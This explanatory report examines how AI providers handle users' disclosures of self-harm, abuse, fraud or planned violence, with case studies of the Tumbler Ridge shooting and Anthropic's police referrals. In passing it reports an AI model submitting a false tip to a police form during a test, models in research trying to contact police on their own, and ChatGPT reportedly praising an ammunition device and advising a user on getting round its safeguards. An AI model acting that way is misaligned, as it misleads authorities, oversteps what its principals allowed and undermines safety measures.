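# How an AI should act when it alone knows of a serious risk

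## What it means for an AI alone to know of a danger, and what it can do

People bring problems of every kind to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some users mention a serious danger that they have told nobody else about, such as a suicide plan, a violent partner, a stranger who keeps asking for money, or a plan to attack someone. Therapists, crisis lines and banks have long had to decide what to do with such knowledge, under laws and professional habits that took decades to form. AI companies have faced these decisions for only a few years and mostly follow their own rules.

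In an invented case, a woman called Marta asks an assistant to help her write a letter to her landlord about ending a lease early. When the assistant asks why she is moving, she writes that her husband choked her on Sunday and has threatened to kill her if she leaves, and that she has told nobody else. She then asks whether the letter should mention the deposit.

The assistant now has *sole knowledge*, meaning that it has learned of a harm and no one outside the conversation who could prevent it knows. Her husband knows, but he is the danger. What can happen next falls into three categories.

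*Escalation* means passing information about the risk to someone outside the conversation, with or without Marta's consent. It is a *referral* when the company behind the assistant sends the information, unasked, to the police or another state authority, and an *alert* when the information goes to a parent, a contact the user has chosen or a support service. *Encouragement* means trying repeatedly, within the conversation, to get the user to tell someone who can help. The assistant might ask whether the sister has a spare room, give Marta the number of a domestic-violence line, and return to the subject once the letter is done. *Silence* means doing neither. An assistant would be silent if it only polished the letter and wished her luck, or if it only refused to help an attacker choose a weapon, because refusing does not involve anyone else.

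### What the model can do

The model is the trained program that writes the replies. In an ordinary chat, it can only receive text and return text to the user's screen. It cannot make phone calls, and it usually has no reliable way to tell who Marta is or where she lives. It runs only when she sends a message, so it cannot check on her the next morning. If it promised to call the police, it could not keep that promise. It can only choose whether to raise the danger, how plainly to do so, and how often to come back to it.

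A model's output can reach strangers when a product connects it to a web browser or an email account. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, though it had none. The site's records marked the tip as spam, no detective received it, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The model was not trying to protect anyone, so the incident is weak evidence about how a model would treat a real confession. It does show that a model with a browser can send the police a false statement, and that the police may never look at it. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*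 noted that models in Anthropic's research have also tried to contact the police about apparent wrongdoing. Companies have written rules for what a model should do when it finds a danger.

### What the provider can do

The *provider* is the company that runs the AI and can read, review and pass on its conversations. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that this makes the provider a third party to any conversation between a user and a commercial assistant. The developer decides when the system intervenes and can change that at will, while users cannot inspect the monitoring. When people ask whether "the AI" should have called the police, they are nearly always asking about a decision that is the provider's to make.

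Providers reach such decisions in stages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a fairly full account of one company's sequence:

1. **Detection.** Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Some of these are classifiers, programs that score a text for signs of a given kind of content; others are reasoning models that read it at more length. Hash-matching compares files with fingerprints of known illegal material, which makes it useless for a confession that nobody has typed before.
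2. **Review.** Trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, since a detector can pick up a signal without grasping what the user meant.
3. **Decision.** Staff may dismiss the case, close the account, or pass it to investigators who assess the risk against structured criteria. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

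Most cases that end in a penalty stay between the company and the user. Some flags may never reach a human. OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content" in *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), its page on content moderation. Anthropic has a similar arrangement under its *Usage Policy* (2026), in which a Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and separate real-time safeguards can block a reply before the user sees it. The team's work can also lead to an arrest. In 2026, Anthropic reported a Florida woman's messages and deputies arrested her at home, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026).

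A provider's *threshold* is the set of facts that must be present before it escalates. It often includes *imminence*, meaning that the harm is about to happen, so waiting would forfeit the chance to prevent it. OpenAI's threshold for going to the police includes imminence, but the company applies it flexibly because a user who plans violence may never type out the target, the means and the date. When a government asks for user data, Anthropic requires valid legal process unless it believes an emergency may bring imminent physical harm or death. Its privacy policy of July 2026 is looser about disclosures in general, requiring only a good-faith belief that sharing is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property, according to the summary in *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but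 Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that such terms establish what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, or against what threshold. That seems a fair complaint, since the terms permit disclosure without specifying when the company should make it.

American law generally bars technology companies from giving a user's private conversations to others without a judge's permission, but it makes exceptions for child-exploitation images and for emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury. Legal experts explained the rule in *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article republished in 2026 by the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

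### How much the provider knows

If the provider can read an AI's conversations, the company could often discover a danger that only the AI knows of, but it may not look in time. Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier from Colorado, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. He killed himself, and seven bystanders were hurt. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about an explosive called Tannerite, including how much of it he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. OpenAI had the messages, but according to The Star, an investigator there looked for them only after the police had named him. After the explosion, OpenAI set up an internal channel, AutoInvestigator, to alert staff to worrying activity among its 800 million weekly users.

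A company can hold a confession that no system has flagged, or one that a system has flagged but no person has read. The company knows of the danger in the way a therapist would only once somebody reads the confession. Sole knowledge can persist through all of these stages, because the definition counts only people who could prevent the harm, not databases.

How much a provider can know depends on the product. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a service for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. A company that keeps no copy of a conversation can't reread it if a warning comes in later. When another company builds an app on a provider's model, the app's developer may be the one who learns of the danger. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers who learn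 that a child faces imminent harm to refer the case to emergency services and to give the child a way to contact them. Some models run entirely on the user's own computer, where nobody else can see the conversation and the only safeguard is what the model says. Lange leaves open whether anyone owes that user the duties of a provider.

The sequence also has a gap that matters for Marta. OpenAI's reviewers check whether a user has broken the rules or may commit violence, and neither applies to Marta or to a pensioner who asks for help with a bank transfer to a swindler. OpenAI describes crisis advice for users in distress, notices to the parents of some teenagers and a planned contact feature for adults, but no way for staff to identify an adult whom someone else is hurting or robbing. Encouragement from the model may be the only response available to such users.

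### Four kinds of danger

Four kinds of harm come up repeatedly in the practice of AI companies and the older professions, and their differences determine which response makes sense.

| Harm | Who is in danger | The user's position | Can anyone ask for consent? | Who could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | The user | Victim and source of the danger at once | Yes, though a crisis may distort the answer | Friends and family, a crisis line, a clinician, emergency services |
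| Abuse | The user, and often children in the home | Usually the victim | Yes with an adult; a child can consent only in part | Friends, a support service, child protection, the police |
| Fraud | The user's savings | Victim, often without believing it | Yes, but the deception shapes the answer | The bank, family, the police |
| Planned violence | Other people | The threat | Rarely to any purpose, and asking gives a warning | The police, the intended target, people close to the user |

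Whether to report a danger depends mostly on consent. Marta can refuse a call to the police, and she may have good reasons to, since she knows her husband and the provider does not. A fraud victim can also refuse, but only because of false beliefs the swindler planted. In cases of planned violence, the people at risk are not in the conversation, and the user has no right to refuse on their behalf. OpenAI's rule on notifying the police is consistent with this, since it covers harm to others but not harm to oneself.

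The rows overlap in practice. A user who describes abuse may be the abuser, and some people who plan to kill others also plan to die, as Livelsberger did.

### Why sole knowledge cuts both ways

The argument for escalating has four steps.

1. If nobody intervenes, the harm may well happen.
2. Someone outside the conversation could prevent it if they knew.
3. Nobody who could prevent it does know.
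4. So unless the user, the AI or the provider tells someone, nobody will act.

Suppose a colleague had seen the marks on Marta's neck and had an 80% chance of getting her to safety. The provider's silence would then make a difference only in the 20% of cases where the colleague failed, rather than in every case, as it does without the colleague.

The argument for holding back starts from the same third premise. If nobody else knows, nobody else can confirm the story, and the AI has only what one person typed. In Marta's case, the colleague who would have rescued her would also have been a second witness. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the reporters of The Star's article that false positives include people writing fiction or engaging in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to test how a chatbot handles them. Anyone who acts on uncorroborated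 stories will be wrong more often than someone who acts on corroborated ones.

A little algebra shows how the two effects pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *q* the chance that someone else would step in anyway, *L* the loss if the harm happens and *E* the cost of a needless intervention. If intervening always worked and did no damage in the real cases, escalation would beat silence whenever

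*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*E*.

Suppose that with the colleague, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8. Escalation is then worthwhile if *L* is more than about 0.56 times *E*. Without her, *q* drops to zero, which favours escalation, but *p* drops too. If *p* falls only to 0.8, the case for escalating is stronger than before. If it falls below about 0.64, the case is weaker, and at 0.3 the loss would have to be more than twice the harm of a false alarm. These figures are invented, and a death is so much worse than an unwanted police visit that *L* may outweigh everything else. But *p* can be very small, because even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when few users are in real danger.

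Two of the premises are less certain than they seem. The claim that nobody else knows comes from the same unconfirmed source as the rest of the story; Marta may have told her sister last month, or a neighbour may already have called the police. An outsider who could prevent the harm may also cause it. If officers knock at Marta's door, talk to her husband and leave, she could be in more danger than before.

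Encouragement avoids much of this difficulty. If Marta is a novelist, she gets a helpline number she does not need. If she is telling the truth and the assistant persuades her to ring her sister, someone who can ask questions and drive a car will then also know of the danger. But encouragement depends on the user. Someone who means to kill has every reason to ignore it, and it may not work in time for someone with an hour to live.

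### Three tests

Any practice for handling such confessions, whether an AI company's or an older profession's, can pass or fail on three counts.

A practice passes the test of *trust* if the person who confided could have known beforehand who might read her words and when they would pass them on, and would have had reason to accept those terms. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, holds that an assistant that presents itself as an adviser should meet the standard of a lawyer or a doctor. It would pass nothing on unless the user had expressly agreed, except in rare situations. Erickson gives the example of a criminal investigation. The hard cases all concern this exception, and Erickson does not say how wide it should be. Still, by this standard, a provider that does not disclose its threshold for making referrals fails the test, even if every referral it makes is correct.

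*Deterred disclosure* is the effect on everyone else, who may not confide a risk because they expect someone to pass it on. Deterred disclosure and broken trust can occur separately. A secret rule wrongs the people it catches but deters nobody until newspapers report the first arrest. A published rule may drive frightened people away even if it is perfectly fair. Those people avoid the risk of a referral but also lose the encouragement, and the provider loses the information it would need for any escalation. This loss is hard to measure because there is no record of a message that Marta decides not to send.

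*Verification* concerns what anyone could check before acting. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, told The Star that when a user makes a threat, his team looks into where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they seem to have the means to carry it out. A chatbot's provider has one advantage because, as Marple pointed out, a long conversation provides far more evidence than a search for how to make a bomb. But a reviewer still cannot check physical evidence, such as Marta's neck.

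The police can, which is one reason Marple thinks that they, and not company employees, should determine which threats are credible. He wants lawmakers to require chatbot companies to report suspicious activity, as banks do. Zadig replied that such a requirement might legally make the companies agents of the government and their investigations unconstitutional searches. In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* likewise cautions against putting reporting first, on grounds of privacy and constitutional rights, although it also objects that American companies have been making these decisions with no Canadian regulator able to scrutinise them. A police check is also an intervention, and OpenAI has given the distress of an interrogation as a reason for not reporting cases that might turn out to be nothing. Mike German, a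 former FBI agent, doubted that the police could keep up, because more reports might overwhelm them and they can do little with one that is late or vague.

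## Tumbler Ridge: a violent user whom OpenAI banned but did not report

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town of about 2,400 people in north-eastern British Columbia, Canada. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people there and then herself. Eight months earlier, staff at OpenAI had reviewed her ChatGPT account, closed it and, after some argument, decided not to tell the police. Nobody at the company had looked at Livelsberger's messages before the Las Vegas explosion, so this case, unlike that one, tests the company's judgement and the rule its staff were applying.

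### From the flag to the attack

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of Van Rootselaar, then 17, for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to give the conversations to the police. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company decided that the account did not meet it. OpenAI banned her that month and did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town.

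She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system meant to catch returning banned users missed. On 10 February she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, drove to her former secondary school, and killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and a teaching assistant. OpenAI employees contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and gave that to the police as well.

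OpenAI's fullest account of its decision is a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, dated 26 February. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban and the second account. Other details come from news reports, including two *Mother Jones* articles summarised in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The most damaging claims come from people suing the company.

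| | OpenAI's position | Press reports | Allegations in the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her use of ChatGPT | It broke the rules on violence | She described gun violence over several days | She used it to plan the attack |
| The decision in June 2025 | Reviewers found no credible and imminent planning | About a dozen employees debated a referral | Safety staff recommended a referral, and leaders including the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled them |
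| ChatGPT's replies | The company asked the court to keep the logs sealed | It praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed, and advised her on getting round its safeguards | It answered requests for violent sexual fantasies from a user who had said she was a minor |

What needs fixing depends on who decided not to report the user, which is disputed. If reviewers were following a rule that told them not to report, the rule was at fault. But if they wanted to call the police and executives stopped them, a better rule might have made no difference. O'Leary wrote only that "we" had not identified such planning, which doesn't establish who made the decision.

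Her wording also differs from the threshold. OpenAI's rule concerned a *risk* of harm, but the company explained its decision by saying there was no *planning*. A teenager who writes about shootings for days may be dangerous long before she has a plan, and reviewers who look for a plan will miss the danger.

### What OpenAI changed

Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. They said they were disappointed that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated detectors should be.

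She also wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. Several months earlier, it had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing to help refine them. The criteria no longer required a stated target, means and timing. Under the new protocol, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. OpenAI published the same flexible criteria for all users on 28 April.

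O'Leary did not say exactly when the looser criteria took effect. If they did so before 10 February, OpenAI had a rule that covered Van Rootselaar's old conversations but had not used it to re-examine them. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported on 5 March that Solomon wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the RCMP.

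That spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

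Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day, or about one for every four million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. It is also about seven times the number of emergency requests for user data that governments made in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026. Over those six months, OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child-exploitation material. Assessing a conversation about violence takes far more judgement than recognising an illegal image.

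OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that the referrals work. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation. Those dates put the arrest around 20 June, so this referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The case shows that a referral can pass through two governments and lead to an arrest, but it is unknown whether this one saved the boy's life.

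OpenAI has promised to publish more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reported that the first Community Safety Report will appear in early 2027, cover the second half of 2026, and include "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes, and without them nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 200 people were dangerous.

### Canada's response and the lawsuits

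The federal government first put pressure on OpenAI. According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, the government reconvened an expert panel on online harms from Justin Trudeau's time as prime minister and threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices. On the day of the Ottawa meeting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy urged Solomon and the minister for Canadian identity and culture to bring chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. The pressure got results within two days, but OpenAI could still set its own reporting threshold and change it again.

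The victims' families began suing OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on 29 April. Mediation failed, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the company for walking away from it (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). In early September, staff and former pupils of the school added 30 suits to the families' seven (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. Its lawyers said any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit in California.

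The plaintiffs allege negligence. One question in such a case is whether OpenAI owed any duty to people it had never dealt with. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled on whether therapists owe such a duty.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, the American statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley held that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling is about sealing court records and does not settle when a company may go to the police. Still, if other judges agree with her, AI companies will find it harder to argue that the Act prohibits disclosure.

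### Would a report have prevented the attack?

British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. A report in June 2025 would have done so only if the police had read it, learned something new from it, had a lawful way to act, and taken action that still had an effect in February.

The police already knew of Van Rootselaar from several mental-health calls, some of which ended with her in hospital under the province's Mental Health Act. They last visited the house in spring 2025, shortly before OpenAI's system flagged her, over concerns about her mental health, including self-harm. Within the previous two years, officers had also seized guns from the home, but the lawful owner successfully petitioned for their return.

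OpenAI could have told the local police that the user had written about shootings over several days. Its reviewers could not check whether a 17-year-old in British Columbia had guns in the house or a psychiatric history, but the police could have checked both in their own files. The two sets of facts were far more alarming together than separately, which is the best reason to think a report would have mattered.

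Canadian law would have given officers some options. They can seize a person's weapons if they have reasonable grounds to think that leaving them would be unsafe, and a court can then order the weapons forfeited and ban the person from having any for up to five years. In British Columbia, they can take someone to a doctor for examination if that person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger someone. A judge can also impose conditions on a person if someone else reasonably fears them. A criminal charge looks less likely, because describing an imaginary shooting to a chatbot is not obviously a threat against anyone. The police had already used their seizure and medical examination powers on this family, and neither had a lasting effect.

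The clearest way a report could have saved lives is by preventing the return of the seized guns. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns came back about a month before the attack. If so, the police probably still held them while OpenAI's staff were debating, and a report could have been on file when someone decided whether to return them. But it is unclear whether she used those guns. Three days after the attack, an RCMP deputy commissioner said that the force had never seized the main gun from the school or the shotgun from the home. A court filing that Global News reported in November claims that the RCMP did return a gun she later used.

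The timing counts against the claim. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old man from Washington state, with conspiracy to murder. They allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations in private messages from November 2025 until the day of the attack, and that in January she asked whether he would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. If the known planning began in November, officers who visited in June might have found a sick and angry teenager with no plan. If the charge is true, Bryant knew far more by January than OpenAI had known in June, and he did not call the police either.

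Her second account may have been the better opportunity for OpenAI to alert the police. She used it after the ban, possibly during the months of planning, and evidence from January would have given the police much more to act on than evidence from June. OpenAI should be able to tell from its logs whether the account contained any such evidence.

Hindsight makes the case for reporting look stronger than it did in June 2025, as some invented figures show. Suppose the police had a 90% chance of reading a June report properly, a 50% chance of acting on it, and a 30% chance that their action would still have an effect in February. The report would then have had about a 13% chance of stopping the attack. With eight lives at stake, that amounts to saving roughly one life on average, and nobody would hesitate to report a person who was certain to kill. In June, however, reviewers saw an account that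 resembled those of other people who write about violence and never hurt anyone. If one such user in a thousand went on to attack, reporting them all would save about one life for every 900 referrals. OpenAI gave up a real chance to prevent the killings, but the public evidence does not show that a report would have prevented them.

### How close must the danger be?

The argument for a lower reporting threshold is mostly an argument against requiring that the danger be imminent. A therapist who hears something worrying on Monday can ask about it again on Thursday, so it may be reasonable to wait until the danger is clearer. OpenAI gave up that option when it banned Van Rootselaar, because the ban made its staff unlikely to see the further signs that its reporting rule required. June was therefore the last chance to act that OpenAI could count on, and in that sense the danger was already imminent,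 even though the attack was eight months away.

Attacks of this kind can also take months to prepare, as this one allegedly did. A company that reports only people who are about to act leaves the police very little time. An earlier report allows time for a conversation with the family, a check on the guns or an appointment with a doctor, all of which are gentler than an emergency response.

OpenAI's revised criteria keep the word "imminent", but a danger with no stated target, means or date is hard to call imminent in the ordinary sense. In practice, reviewers probably now decide by whether they find the danger credible. That may well be a better rule, but it would be more honest to drop "imminent" from the published policy, because a user who reads it there will expect more protection than she has.

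Civil libertarians can reasonably reply that many people who describe "scenarios involving gun violence" are writing novels, playing games or venting anger. Requiring an imminent threat keeps most of these people out of police files, and reviewers can check for one by looking for facts such as a date or a named school. They have to judge credibility by impression, and impressions tend to go against people who are mentally ill or who write strangely.

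A mistaken referral can do serious harm. The Brazilian farmer was detained for 54 days before any conviction. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. A company can send a referral without a judge's approval. OpenAI lets users appeal bans but has not described any way to contest a referral, which a user may not learn about until the police arrive.

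Solomon asked OpenAI to take messages that people wrote to ChatGPT in 2025, under the old threshold, and judge them by whatever rule it had adopted since. That fails the test of trust. It could also deter people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts and might tell a chatbot about them before they could face telling a doctor.

These objections are strongest against automatic reporting, or against a rule so loose that it sends the police thousands of names. They are weaker in a case like Van Rootselaar's, where reviewers had already found a violation serious enough for a ban and a dozen people had reportedly considered the case. For the few cases like this, it seems right to ask whether the danger is credible and whether the company will get another chance to act, but no longer whether an attack is imminent. But if OpenAI's outcome data eventually show that most of its 200 referrals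 concerned harmless people, the case for keeping the imminence requirement will be much stronger.

### What a ban achieves

A ban stops ChatGPT from helping the user through that account and shows her that she has broken the rules. OpenAI also tries to close a banned user's other accounts and stop her from opening new ones. In this case, the ban worked until she opened a new account, which OpenAI did not notice for months.

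A ban protects OpenAI's product from misuse better than it protects the people a violent user might attack. If OpenAI bans her without telling anyone, nobody who could help learns of the danger, and the assistant can no longer try to persuade her to talk to a doctor or a relative. The user also learns from the ban that the company has noticed her. She can then rephrase her questions as fiction, move to another company's chatbot, or run a model on her own computer.

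The company could instead keep the account open under restrictions. The model would refuse anything to do with weapons and keep urging the user to get help, while investigators watched for signs of a plan. They might then have better grounds for a referral later. But the company would be secretly watching someone who believes her conversation is private, and it would rely on the model behaving well for months. If the Mother Jones reports are right, ChatGPT called Van Rootselaar's ammunition device "super cute" and advised her on improving it, in which case continued contact with it would have been worse than a ban.

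OpenAI's newer measures mostly extend its approach of cutting users off. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times. An automatic cut-off would also end the conversation for a worried user who has just admitted to a violent thought for the first time.

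Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, and it is working on similar alerts for account pauses. Van Rootselaar was 17 when she was banned, so an alert could have reached her mother if the feature had existed and the two had linked their accounts. Her mother held a firearms licence and could have moved the guns out of the house. Her mother was also one of the first two people she killed, and according to the FBI, Van Rootselaar had often talked about killing members of her family. A parent who receives an alert may be able to step in quietly but may also be in danger, and the company cannot tell whether they are.

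## Florida: a user arrested after Anthropic reported her messages

OpenAI said it had found no imminent plan in Van Rootselaar's conversations. Fifteen months after OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, a woman in Florida named a target, a weapon and a time in messages that Anthropic's reviewers read. Anthropic reported her, and she was soon charged with a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

### From the messages to the charge

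At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, the woman, a 30-year-old from Bonita Springs, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" at that moment. At 1:07 the next morning she wrote that this was the last chance, that she was done, and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes both messages from local coverage of the arrest report.

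According to that report, Anthropic's software monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content. It flagged her messages as severe and sent them to human reviewers, who contacted law enforcement. The reviewer had judged the threat credible, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Deputies from the Lee County Sheriff's Office, which she had threatened, detained her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, four days after the first message. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November, as Constantin reported. No outcome appears to have become public since.

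The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told the television station WINK News that the user had described using AI like a "diary". If she did use it that way, she did not think she was telling anyone. Parts of her messages don't fit this well. She wrote of a last chance, which is normally a warning to somebody, and she ended with a curse aimed at "you", though she may have been swearing at the software.

Anthropic's reviewers had only her word that she had a gun. The deputies could look for one, but press accounts do not mention whether they found it. Those accounts also quote her messages without Claude's replies, so it is unclear whether Claude tried any encouragement in the 20 hours between the two messages. She had said she would attack that minute and had not done so, which suggests that she was venting or that she had spent the day getting a gun. Anthropic had no good way to tell which without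 visiting her, so it seems right that it told someone who could.

### Other threats typed to Claude

On a Friday in August, a Claude user named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target and claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* relays reporting by The San Francisco Standard that the user later said he had been joking, and that by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. The American Prospect, a political magazine, noted that Anthropic also refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy. The officers had to assess the threat from the company's description.

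On 24 November, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, who disliked one of Claude's answers wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic gave the message and his user information to the FBI, which passed them to the Korean police, according to the Korean reporter 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. Officers traced him through his internet address and went to his flat on 2 December while a special-operations unit stood by. They found no explosives, judged that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot. New Vision (2026) called the visit a raid in its headline, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, but the police described it as a check for explosives and other hazardous materials.

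Both men threatened the company that was reading their messages. Anyone who receives a threat may call the police. Anthropic also had reason to be nervous, because days after the August messages its guards stopped a man in the lobby who said an executive would be killed. Still, the reviewers who assess such threats work for the people the threats name, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would be as quick to report a threat against a user's former wife.

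The referrals were slow for an emergency. Anthropic had reportedly contacted the FBI at once, but the San Francisco police heard nothing for more than three days, and the Korean police arrived after eight days. If either man had meant to act immediately, the officers would have come too late.

### Permission without an obligation

The closest American law to a rule for these reports is the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. A provider may give the authorities a user's messages, but only those related to the emergency, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this permission with providers' legal duty to report child-exploitation material once they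 know of it.

The reviewer's belief only has to be in good faith, so disclosing messages because of an honest mistake is lawful. The Act also lets companies stay silent, so it did not require OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar and would not have required Anthropic to report the woman in Florida. Whether a company owes potential victims anything under negligence law is a separate question. Another exception lets a provider disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, which could cover a threat to bomb its offices even if nobody is likely to get hurt.

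The Act may not cover chatbots. Judge Corley found on 3 December that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and Cheon and colleagues do not settle the question. If the Act does not apply, neither does its general ban on disclosure or the permission that is an exception to that ban. A company's own promises might then be the main limit on what it can disclose.

Anthropic's promises are inconsistent. According to a Tom's Hardware passage in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), Anthropic's privacy policy is looser than its policy on government requests, and its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 uses a third standard, danger of death or serious physical injury. That report lists no emergency requests from the police. It does not count the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative, so it does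 not show how common they are.

### Can someone threaten a sheriff by writing to a machine?

Under Florida Statute 836.10, a person commits a second-degree felony by sending or posting written threats of death, injury or a mass shooting in a way that could let someone else see them. The case against the woman may depend on that last condition.

A prosecutor can argue that Anthropic's staff could read her messages and that one of them did. Her lawyer can reply that she was writing to a program and expected no human to read it. If a message counts as a threat merely because a company's employee might read it, then the same words in an unsent email draft or an online document would count too, and few people would call those threats to anyone. The Korean man's message is easier to classify, because he wrote about "your headquarters" to the company's own product.

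Her state of mind also matters. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state may punish a threat only if the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see it as a threat. Someone who believes that only a machine will read her words could fairly claim that she never thought about how a person would take them.

That defence gets weaker with each news story about the monitoring, because the next defendant will find it harder to claim she thought nobody would see her messages. Telling users plainly who may read their chats is fair to them, but it also makes them easier to convict.

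### Where information is supposed to go

A court's verdict on the woman would not settle whether Anthropic was right to report her messages. Cheon and colleagues examine Anthropic's decision using *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, every setting in which people share information has norms about where it may go next, and passing it on against those norms breaches their privacy. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects him to tell a liver specialist. If he tells her employer, he wrongs her, even if many other people already know.

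Nissenbaum describes each transfer of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. If any of these changes, it is a new transfer and needs its own justification.

Cheon and colleagues divide a police report into five stages. In the Florida case, the *conversation* stage was when the woman wrote to Claude and Anthropic held her messages to produce replies. At *detection*, Anthropic's software scanned the messages for signs of danger. At *review*, a person read them. At *referral*, Anthropic reported them, perhaps with details of her account. *Subsequent use* began once the messages could serve as evidence in a criminal case, because the purpose of using them then changed from preventing a shooting to punishing her for threatening one.

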